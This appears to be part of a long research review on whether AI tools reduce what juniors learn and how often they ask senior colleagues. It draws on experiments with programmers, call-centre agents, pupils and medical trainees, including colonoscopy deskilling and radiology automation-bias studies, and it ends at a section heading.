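This is good evidence that an AI tool can cause people to collaborate less, even though some of the authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. It tells us less about juniors' questions. The developers who qualified were mostly people others came to for help, and project management included dealing with other people's reports and proposed changes. They may have received fewer requests, or preferred writing code to answering them. In the second case, a newcomer could find seniors harder to reach without having asked an AI anything.

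Company records have so far shown less change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 workers at large firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers attributed this difference to workers being able to change how they handle their own email, whereas changing meetings requires other people's cooperation. Workers can usually decide for themselves whether to ask a colleague for help, so this habit might change as easily as email did. Total hours cannot show whether it has, because time spent on email includes both juniors' questions and company newsletters.

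None of these researchers counted how many questions juniors asked seniors before and after the juniors got AI. *At What Cost?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found a broader gap, with most research looking at a developer working with an AI and little at developers working with each other when AI is available. A company that kept its chat archives could begin to measure the change in questions, but it would need to decide in advance who counted as a junior, identify requests for help, and compare teams that received AI at different times. It would also have to account for changes in the number of juniors, since a team that stops hiring them will record fewer of their questions even if the remaining juniors ask as often as before.

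Such a count would miss conversations at people's desks, but it could distinguish juniors who now ask their seniors less from those who ask them as much as before and also ask an AI extra questions. *Dataset For: From Disruptions to Discussions* (2025), the public data from the study by Salomon and colleagues, includes the developers' backgrounds, so researchers could look for differences by experience. But it covers only 30 people over a couple of weeks, with no observations from before they had AI, so it could not show how much any of them had changed.

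## Do people learn less when they ask AI?

A junior who asks an AI may still learn from the answers, and may learn more than she would from a senior who is too busy to explain. Researchers can test this by giving a randomly chosen group access to an AI, then having everyone take a test without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment close to the payments engineer's situation. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code with Trio: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and code that fetches records and handles any that are missing. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that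 could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. The other half had the same instructions and could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. With a gap of this size, a typical person without AI would outscore roughly three-quarters of the people with it. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Several of them spent a long time on their questions to the AI, up to 11 minutes in total. All the AI users completed both tasks, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

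The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. An engineer who reviews AI-written code has to find errors in it, so the debugging result matters most for oversight. That result is less certain than the overall gap, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance and the whole quiz had only 14 questions.

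Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". Most knew how to program but were new to Trio. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so seniors may also learn less when they use AI to learn something new. The least experienced group was too small to show whether the effect is larger for juniors.

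The experiment was also short, and participants took the quiz minutes after the task. They earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. An engineer who has to use a library for the next year might go back and learn what she missed, or she might keep asking the AI.

### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

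| What they did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
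| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the people who had no AI. On these figures, the whole drop in scores came from people who used the AI to produce or repair code, and asking for explanations did not lower scores. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their errors scored lowest and took longest.

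However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well above 67 per cent without it. The groups are also very small, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the second experiment, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Those who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others. The loss was small, but it followed a session of about 15 minutes.

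Most of the AI group (61 per cent) said they had mainly used AI to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. This resembles the Trio result, but the people who asked for hints may have differed from the rest to begin with. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 per cent. Because they hadn't used it, their lead over people who never had one probably reflects existing differences between the people, or luck. All these groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but its three easy problems could have missed real differences.

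Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up sooner. In the second experiment, former AI users skipped 10 per cent of the final problems and the other participants skipped 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger in the first experiment, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have left more of them in the AI group. Nobody in either experiment lost anything by skipping, so the finding may not carry over to a job where the code has to work.

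*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the kind of help matters by assigning different kinds to nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The experiment covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Some pupils practised with only textbooks and notes, and some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. A third group had a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

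Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this and similar experiments. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the exam. Because both tools ran on the same model, the experiment gives much better evidence than the Trio patterns that the form of help affects what people learn. Fan cautions that the tutor group may have had a loss that the experiment didn't detect.

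The tutor group did far better than everyone else in practice, but had no advantage on the exam either. A teacher who watched only the practice sessions would have badly overestimated these pupils.

### Why getting stuck may help

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later and in new situations. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable. For example, students who test themselves on a chapter usually remember it longer than students who reread it, even though rereading feels easier. Fan applies this to AI, arguing that the effort of recalling, checking and correcting is part of how a skill forms. An assistant that does this work by default would also remove the chance to learn from it.

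A related idea, productive failure, comes from the learning scientist Manu Kapur. Students first attempt a problem they haven't been taught to solve, and usually fail, before a teacher explains it. Kapur found that they often understand the idea better than students who hear the explanation first, perhaps because they discover what they don't know by failing. Both the attempt and the explanation matter. A junior who gets an immediate answer from AI skips the attempt, while one who struggles alone may never get the explanation.

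The Trio experiment fits this account. The median participant without AI ran into three errors and the median AI user into one, and some errors could teach people how the library works. For example, one error occurs when a programmer runs a function and gives Trio the result instead of the function itself, which Trio needs in order to control when it runs. Someone who works out the mistake learns one of the ideas on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think learning from errors explains much of the gap, especially in debugging. This remains a hypothesis because they did not control how many errors people met.

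Some difficulties teach nothing useful. In a pilot study, people without AI lost so much time to Python's rules for formatting text and handling errors that only 60 per cent finished. The researchers added hints on these rules because they had nothing to do with Trio. Beginners can also have too little help to make progress. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who received only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than those told what to change, and a mixture of the two worked best.

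Somebody has to judge whether being stuck is helping a learner or wasting her time. The senior engineer did this when he asked the junior what she thought had happened to the payment request before telling her anything. An AI can ask the same question, but the Trio assistant would write the code for anyone who wanted it.

### What call-centre agents kept

The best evidence that people can learn a trade from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat, and the assistant suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average.

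Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, about 30 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as agents without it after more than six months. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The assistant's makers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further on the company's own chats, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. Good agents do many things that are hard to state as rules, such as calming an angry customer or asking enough questions before settling on a diagnosis. Managers coaching weaker agents often told them only to work faster. The model could pick up the top agents' habits from examples, as Polanyi's apprentice does, without anyone putting them into words. After the assistant arrived, weaker agents' messages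 also became more like those of strong agents.

Agents seem to have learned from the assistant rather than only copying its suggestions. During its occasional breakdowns, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, they still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it. Agents who had used it for only a month had gained little speed, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely got faster, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

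This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can pass on tacit knowledge. The AI's suggestions drew on experts' behaviour without anyone having to write their know-how down as rules, and novices appear to have kept some of it during outages. But the outages were rare and not random, so the estimates are imprecise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also measure only how long chats took during outages, and an agent can be quicker without being better. Some of what agents kept may have been stock phrases, since the assistant's suggestions included lines such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Agents also still had weekly meetings with their managers, so they had the AI in addition to human coaching.

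The people who relied most on AI learned least in the Trio experiment and most in the call centre. One likely reason is that a call-centre agent still conducts the whole conversation, with an expert's example in front of her. She immediately sees how the customer responds to a suggested reply, and may face a similar customer the same afternoon. A programmer who pastes in working code sees only that it works. The agents also had months to learn, while the programmers had half an hour. The two studies also tested different things, and an agent can learn to close chats faster without being able to explain why a suggestion is wrong, which an overseer must be able to do.

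Even if AI teaches juniors well, it may depend on seniors for its training data. The best agents in the study followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although this slightly reduced the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these agents stop writing original answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to train on and may handle new problems badly.

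*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports the same pattern in a large randomised trial on Alibaba's shopping platform, where customer ratings rose most for the agents who had been rated lowest and fell for those who had been rated highest. The AI did not reduce how often customers had to come back for more help. The researchers left the question of whether agents learned anything or lost skills to future work.

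### Longer follow-ups and newer models

Trials that test people again after a delay have mostly involved students, and their results conflict. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan describes, 120 people studied a topic with either unrestricted use of a chatbot or traditional methods. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, those with an AI assistant did moderately better on a supervised test without it and kept most of that gain a week later. The gains were again concentrated among people who had used the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had the AI.

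The largest gain in Fan's review comes from a trial in which the AI commented on learners' own attempts instead of giving them answers to copy. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise responding to other people with empathy, with an AI assessing and advising them. Participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, a larger effect than the loss in the Trio experiment. A senior engineer gives a junior similar help when reviewing their code.

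Across these trials, people who used AI sometimes learned more and sometimes less, and the result tended to depend on whether they still did the thinking themselves. Fan points out that this explanation is unproven, because researchers have randomised access to AI or the kind of help it gives, but never how much thinking a person does. Someone assigned a tutor that gives hints, for example, can still click through them without reading them.

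Most of these experiments also used chat assistants that are now old. Current coding agents can carry out a whole task from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to leave users with even less understanding than the chat assistant in their study did. That seems likely for users who only hand over tasks, since even writing a careful question made participants in that study reread the instructions. But newer models can also give better explanations to users who ask for them, so the gap in understanding between these two kinds of user might grow.

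### AI compared with a senior colleague

None of these trials gave the comparison group an experienced colleague to question. The pupils had textbooks, the Trio programmers had a search engine, and the support agents had whatever coaching they already received. Shen and Tamkin list help from other people among the comparisons they did not make. Their experiment therefore measured how much less people learn when they use AI instead of working a problem out alone, whereas a junior who asks AI instead of a senior colleague is replacing help from a person.

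The loss of learning from that replacement could be smaller. A senior who hands over corrected code, like an AI, keeps the junior from making errors she would learn from, and being told "use the other function" may teach her no more than a pasted solution. The loss could also be larger, because a senior can teach things that a quiz on a programming library wouldn't measure. Liu and colleagues contrast AI with a mentor who notices that a student keeps coming back for answers and stops giving them to talk about how to learn. But many seniors never do this.

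The 24 per cent gain from conversations in Sandvik's call-centre experiment can't be compared with the 15 per cent gain from AI in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The first was measured in sales and the second in solved problems, and the agents differed in how much help they already had.

A direct test would randomly assign new employees to take their questions to an AI, a senior colleague or both. Months later, the researchers would give them unfamiliar problems to solve alone, including some where the obvious answer is wrong, as with the payment that timed out. The seniors would need to keep their usual workloads; otherwise the trial would compare AI with more attentive help than most juniors get.

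## What has happened to trainees in medicine?

The effects of a new technology on juniors are easier to see in medicine than in most office work, because doctors train in formal stages and hospitals record what doctors find. After medical school, doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients under senior doctors, called attendings in American hospitals. Residents gain independence gradually, as the attending moves from watching them do a procedure to staying within reach, and eventually to only reviewing the work afterwards. The body that accredits American residencies defines these levels of supervision. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility*, a survey of pathology programme directors, asked which level their senior residents reach in each of 51 common tasks.

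Much of the teaching happens in conversation. The resident presents a patient's case aloud, says what she thinks is wrong and proposes a plan, and the supervisor asks why. For *An Offer You Can't Refuse*, researchers observed discussions like these and interviewed residents and supervisors. Supervisors constantly judged how far to trust the resident, and one way they showed trust was to stop asking questions to check her work. Residents therefore tended to take a string of questions as a sign of distrust, even when the supervisor only wanted to think the case through with them. One resident said that such conversations turned into "a kind of exam".

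Embarrassment also keeps residents from asking senior colleagues questions, as it did the call-centre agents. In *Facilitated Peer Discussion for Promoting Better Resident Wellness in Anesthesia Trainees*, a resident said it was much easier to ask other residents "silly questions" than to ask an attending. So some questions never reached a senior doctor even without AI.

### Surgeons who no longer needed a second pair of hands

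The best-documented failure of medical apprenticeship involved robotic surgery rather than chatbots. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years comparing how residents learned traditional and robotic surgery at five sites. He also interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

A surgeon can't do traditional open surgery alone, so a resident holds tissue out of the way and helps with the stitching. The attending hands over more of the operation as the resident improves, and Beane found that this worked well. A surgical robot lets one surgeon at a console control the camera and all the instruments, so the attending can do nearly everything alone. The attending no longer needs the resident to operate, and letting her do so slows the operation down, so she mostly watches. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents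 get "ten to twenty times less practice".

A minority became competent anyway, through practices their hospitals did not approve of, which Beane called "shadow learning". They specialised early in robotic technique and got less general training as a result. They practised away from patients, for example on simulators, and looked for chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required.

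These residents could still ask the expert in the room anything, but they lost the work itself, like the supermarket butchers on the wrapping machine. The case is good evidence that taking work away from juniors can stop most of them from acquiring a skill, and that watching an expert does not always make up for it. It is weak evidence about what happens when juniors ask AI instead of senior colleagues, since a resident who asks a chatbot about a patient's rash still has to examine the patient. Beane studied how people learned, and did not follow the residents' later patients to see how much harm the missing practice did.

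Some surgeons think such losses matter less than people fear. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. His example is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a disaster. But the loss proved acceptable because the technology came to cover the emergencies that the old skill was for, and nobody could have been sure of that when the first residents stopped learning it.

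### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

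Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less attentive without it.

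The fall in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in a comment carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload, rather than the AI, could have lowered detection. A hurried doctor might pull the camera out faster and miss more, but the study had no data on how long doctors took. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

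The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. In an earlier trial, this tool had raised detection by about a fifth. If it worked as well in Poland, something besides loss of skill was probably lowering detection. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that past trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials did worse than usual when it was off.

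The fall also varied between centres. It was largest, at 12 points, in the centre that started with the highest rate, and part of that drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per patient did not change.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study would not be direct evidence about trainees. All 19 doctors had finished their training and had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The study concerns the possible loss of existing skills (deskilling), whereas the worry about juniors is mainly that they will never acquire the skills (never-skilling).

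Later results are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one hospital for three years after it began using AI. The doctors did not get worse at detection without AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study team included developers of the AI, and none of the doctors studied were beginners.

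Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did include less experienced doctors in their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

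| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start, so there is no sign that using AI improved or damaged their own skill.

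The result from Pedersen and colleagues need not contradict the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI had been withdrawn. Experts who relax because they expect to have AI again the next day may recover quickly once it is permanently removed. If so, the Polish doctors were less attentive but had not lost their skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling still needs confirmation.

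The Norwegian study has two weaknesses as evidence about never-skilling. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. It also had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. We might expect beginners to improve over the roughly 17 months between the first phase and the last. Perhaps AI kept these doctors from improving, or they had little left to learn, since they already found more polyps than their experienced colleagues.

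### What residents ask AI

Residents are using AI. The largest study of their use, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, covered OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that answers from the medical literature. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 American clinicians sent it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Residents and fellows (doctors training further in a specialty) used it 1.84 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and doctors in the first decade after graduation used it 2.54 times as much. Three of the *JAMA* study's authors worked for the company behind OpenEvidence, but its usage logs are probably more accurate than clinicians' memories of how often they used it.

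The logs do not show what a resident would have done without the chatbot, but often she would have looked the answer up. In *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, Aronoff and Mueller (2026) asked residents at the University at Buffalo which information sources they used at least weekly. Of the 39 who replied, 23 named the AI tool OpenEvidence and 35 named UpToDate, an online reference work that doctors relied on long before chatbots. The response rate was under 9 per cent, so the survey is weak evidence of how common either is. But the responses suggest that AI competes partly with reference works. If so, residents who ask AI would not always have asked an attending instead.

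In *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) surveyed first- and second-year residents across Japan in January 2025. Of the 2,850 whose answers they analysed, 39 per cent used generative AI to look things up in their clinical work. Among these users, 67.9 per cent said they relied on studying by themselves instead of asking an attending when they had a question, compared with 57.5 per cent of non-users.

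That gap of about ten points could arise because AI draws questions away from attendings, or because residents who dislike asking attendings take up AI sooner. One survey is not enough to tell which. Most residents who did not use AI were already avoiding attendings, so AI can explain only a small part of the habit. AI users also reported better habits than non-users, such as examining patients thoroughly when they suspected an infection. Miwa and colleagues had expected signs of weaker skills and did not find them, but they relied on residents' self-reports, and keener residents may be more likely to try AI.

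No study appears to have measured how many questions residents ask their supervisors before and after they get AI, so the evidence comes from teachers' accounts. Youngjin Cho, who teaches biochemistry and immunology to medical students, told the Association of American Medical Colleges that over the past two years students with a question in class have begun going straight to an AI tool. Patri (2026), who helps run a family medicine residency programme, remembers the first resident who came to her with an answer from ChatGPT and asked if it was right.

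Patri's resident still took her question to her supervisor, but she asked AI first. The supervisor could find out what the resident believed by asking what she thought of the AI's answer. This is much better for both of them than the payments engineer's private exchange with her AI assistant. But the resident came with a finished answer, so she may not have tried to work it out herself.

Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, worry most about that missing attempt. IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their *Guardian* article, summarises their example. A trainee asked to list the possible diagnoses used to struggle, leave some out, and learn from the omissions, sometimes with embarrassment. Now she can ask OpenEvidence for a nearly perfect list. The earlier struggle is the productive failure that Kapur studied, and there is reason to think losing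 it would matter.

Most doctors may not yet rely on these tools for diagnosis. Fewer than one in seven of the questions that physicians sent to OpenEvidence concerned diagnosis, while a third concerned treatment and management. In the Japanese survey, only 13 per cent of AI users made AI their main source for working out possible diagnoses, and over half still used textbooks. The Japanese figures are nearly two years old, though, and the OpenEvidence figures cover all physicians, including seniors who need less help with diagnosis.

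Experienced doctors can benefit from AI and still doubt that it suits beginners. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches residents, writes that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident that she can keep up with medical facts as they change. AI helps her with the facts, but her residents are still learning what doctors do.

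### When the AI gives bad advice

Trainees who consult AI also need to notice when it is wrong, and several experiments have compared how well people at different stages do this. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers randomised which residents saw a correct estimate and which saw one wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Ten were early-stage residents in their first three years, and ten were advanced residents in their fourth or fifth year who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

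The early-stage residents recommended the right next step (a biopsy, for example) in 77.3 per cent of cases when the AI's estimates were correct, but in 45.3 per cent when they were wrong. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. In cases of cancer that the AI rated low-risk, the early-stage residents got the next step right less than half the time.

The cases were written reports, so the residents did not have to find anything in an image. Nobody worked without AI, which means the experiment cannot show how many mistakes the correct estimates prevented. But studies with real images have found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated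 63 per cent as unremarkable without AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 of these readings with AI and 30 without. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6 per cent and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 per cent, although the feedback as a whole helped both groups.

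Experience does not always protect people this well. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a mammography experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran with 27 radiologists. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the very experienced fell from about 82 to 46 per cent. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a signal that needs confirming, because the studies are small or artificial.

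Advanced residents in the breast-imaging experiment seem to have become hard to mislead with only a few more years of training than the early-stage residents, which is the most encouraging detail for the supply of overseers. However, the advanced residents probably began training before chatbots were common, and learned to read a report without an AI estimate beside it. The early-stage residents may not learn that way, so this comparison cannot show whether they will be as hard to mislead in four years.

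### What AI could add to training

Many medical educators reply that residents have never had as much teaching as they need, and that AI could supply more of it. Because there were too few faculty, especially in rural areas, Patri built a scheme in which senior residents teach junior ones. The German family-medicine trainees turned to AI partly for the same reason. At night, a resident who might otherwise have to wake an attending or decide alone can ask a chatbot instead.

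In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that researchers at NYU Langone Health tested OpenEvidence and another specialised tool on three sets of clinical questions and found that the tools did worse than general-purpose models. A resident who chooses a specialised tool because it seems safer may therefore get a worse answer.

AI can also give trainees practice that does not depend on which patients arrive. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) describes simulated patients for students to interview and recommends prompts that point out missing information without giving away the diagnosis. In *Using ChatGPT as an assessment tool for medical residents in Mexico*, teachers used ChatGPT to write questions for residents, and most of the residents found the questions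 difficult. The teachers did not test whether residents learned more than they would have from ordinary lessons.

Feedback on a trainee's own attempt may be the most promising use of AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then reconsidered their ratings with AI. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said that the AI had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. Helping residents notice what they missed is close to what a good attending does. When residents changed only how confident they felt, the usual reason was trust in the AI, and it is hard to see what they would learn from that.

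None of this yet shows that residents who train with AI become better doctors without it. The Norwegian colonoscopy study is the closest to a test, and the less experienced doctors' advantage did not clearly last without the tool. Those doctors saw a box around each suspected polyp, but they got no explanation and nobody asked what they had seen before the box appeared. An AI tutor that made them commit to an answer before showing its own might work better, as the hint-giving version did for the Turkish pupils. The residents who would gain most from such a tutor work where attendings are scarce, so they also have the fewest people nearby to tell them when it is wrong.

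## How is AI changing the path from junior to senior developer?

Surgical residents lost most of their practice in robotic surgery because the surgeon no longer needed a second pair of hands. Some software developers now describe a similar change in their field, where AI tools can fix small bugs, write routine code and document it. Beginners often started with these tasks.

Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, a study of how AI affects the next generation of developers. Six were seniors with at least six years in the industry. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers, so nearly everything the study reports about workplaces comes from the seniors.

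### Tasks that no longer reach beginners

The seniors said AI let them do work they would once have handed to a beginner. One start-up founder had let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever" on productivity. When the interviewer asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription, he couldn't think of anything. Yet he had learned the trade by doing the same kind of work as a part-time developer, writing code to order, debugging it every day and checking whatever came back.

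One senior at a large electronics company said that juniors' work and what they learned from it had changed little, although he too could now do most of what juniors used to do. Yu and Moon suggest that large companies with formal training keep giving beginners work even when it would be quicker not to. That is plausible, but it rests mainly on a contrast between two companies, and the study's other senior from a large company did not report the same thing.

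A senior developer at a mid-sized company described a simple way to keep work for beginners. Newcomers to her team start with a change as small as adding a missing full stop, which they themselves take through review and release. Later they have to find a problem and try to solve it. Like the tailors' apprentices who began with buttons and hems, they see a finished product early and can do little damage.

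The students talked mostly about mistakes they had never made. One, who had seen only good examples, said, "I don't know what not to do." One of the seniors made a similar point, saying that people become seniors by knowing how work should not be done. Another student got the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he had not relied on ChatGPT. Yu and Moon call these "nearly controlled conditions", but that is too strong a description of one student's impression of two different courses. The Trio experiment is much better evidence on this point.

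For students, the loss can begin before their first job. The student with the two courses at first did his assignments alone, but stopped when classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores. If his experience is common, some juniors will start their first job having made fewer mistakes than their predecessors had.

Yu and Moon argue that neither students nor senior developers are in a position to correct this. Students feel the gap but have no control over courses or hiring. Seniors have more control, but they learned before AI, so the situation looks manageable to them. One senior said he would favour applicants with hands-on experience, though he said juniors were getting fewer chances to do the work.

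But some seniors do see the problem. The start-up founder said that the next generation would lack the experience he used to judge AI's output, and asked who would become the next senior. He had let his juniors go anyway, which suggests that employers' incentives matter at least as much as whether seniors see the problem.

### Ten juniors and a hidden bug

For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied 20 professional software engineers in North America in the summer of 2025. Ten were juniors with at most a year of full-time experience, and ten were seniors with at least five years, including a year or more in an advanced role.

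The first phase was meant to draw out tacit knowledge. Five of the seniors broke familiar jobs into steps, picked out the steps that needed difficult judgements, and considered what might go wrong if they gave each of those steps to AI. They then rated the examples by how well each one demonstrated tacit knowledge.

The highest-rated example, a web application that froze without showing an error message, became the test for the second phase. Three separate faults caused the freeze, one of which made a page redraw itself endlessly. With no error message to paste into an AI, a developer had to watch how the application behaved and form a theory about where to look.

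The ten juniors had 30 minutes to fix it using Cursor, a programming tool whose AI agent can search and edit a project's files by itself. Five of them fixed all three faults, in 13 to 26 minutes. Three others fixed two faults, one fixed only one, and one fixed none. The quickest stopped after seven minutes with a fault still in the code.

Most participants were moderately confident in their fixes, but half rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5. Their average confidence in their ability to code without AI also fell during the session, from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5.

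The juniors used the agent in very different ways. One kept asking for another fix without reading what the agent had already done, and solved one fault. The junior who solved none was wary of the agent and mostly asked it about concepts, but said afterwards that relying on it more would have been better. A third let the agent fix everything, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. That junior finished the job and had a chance to learn from it, much like the programmers in the Trio experiment who had AI write the code and then asked questions about it.

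Nobody attempted the task without AI, and the seniors did not attempt it. The results therefore cannot show whether the agent helped or hurt, or how much better an experienced person would have done. Half an hour is also a short time to understand someone else's application, with or without AI.

### What seniors saw in the prompts

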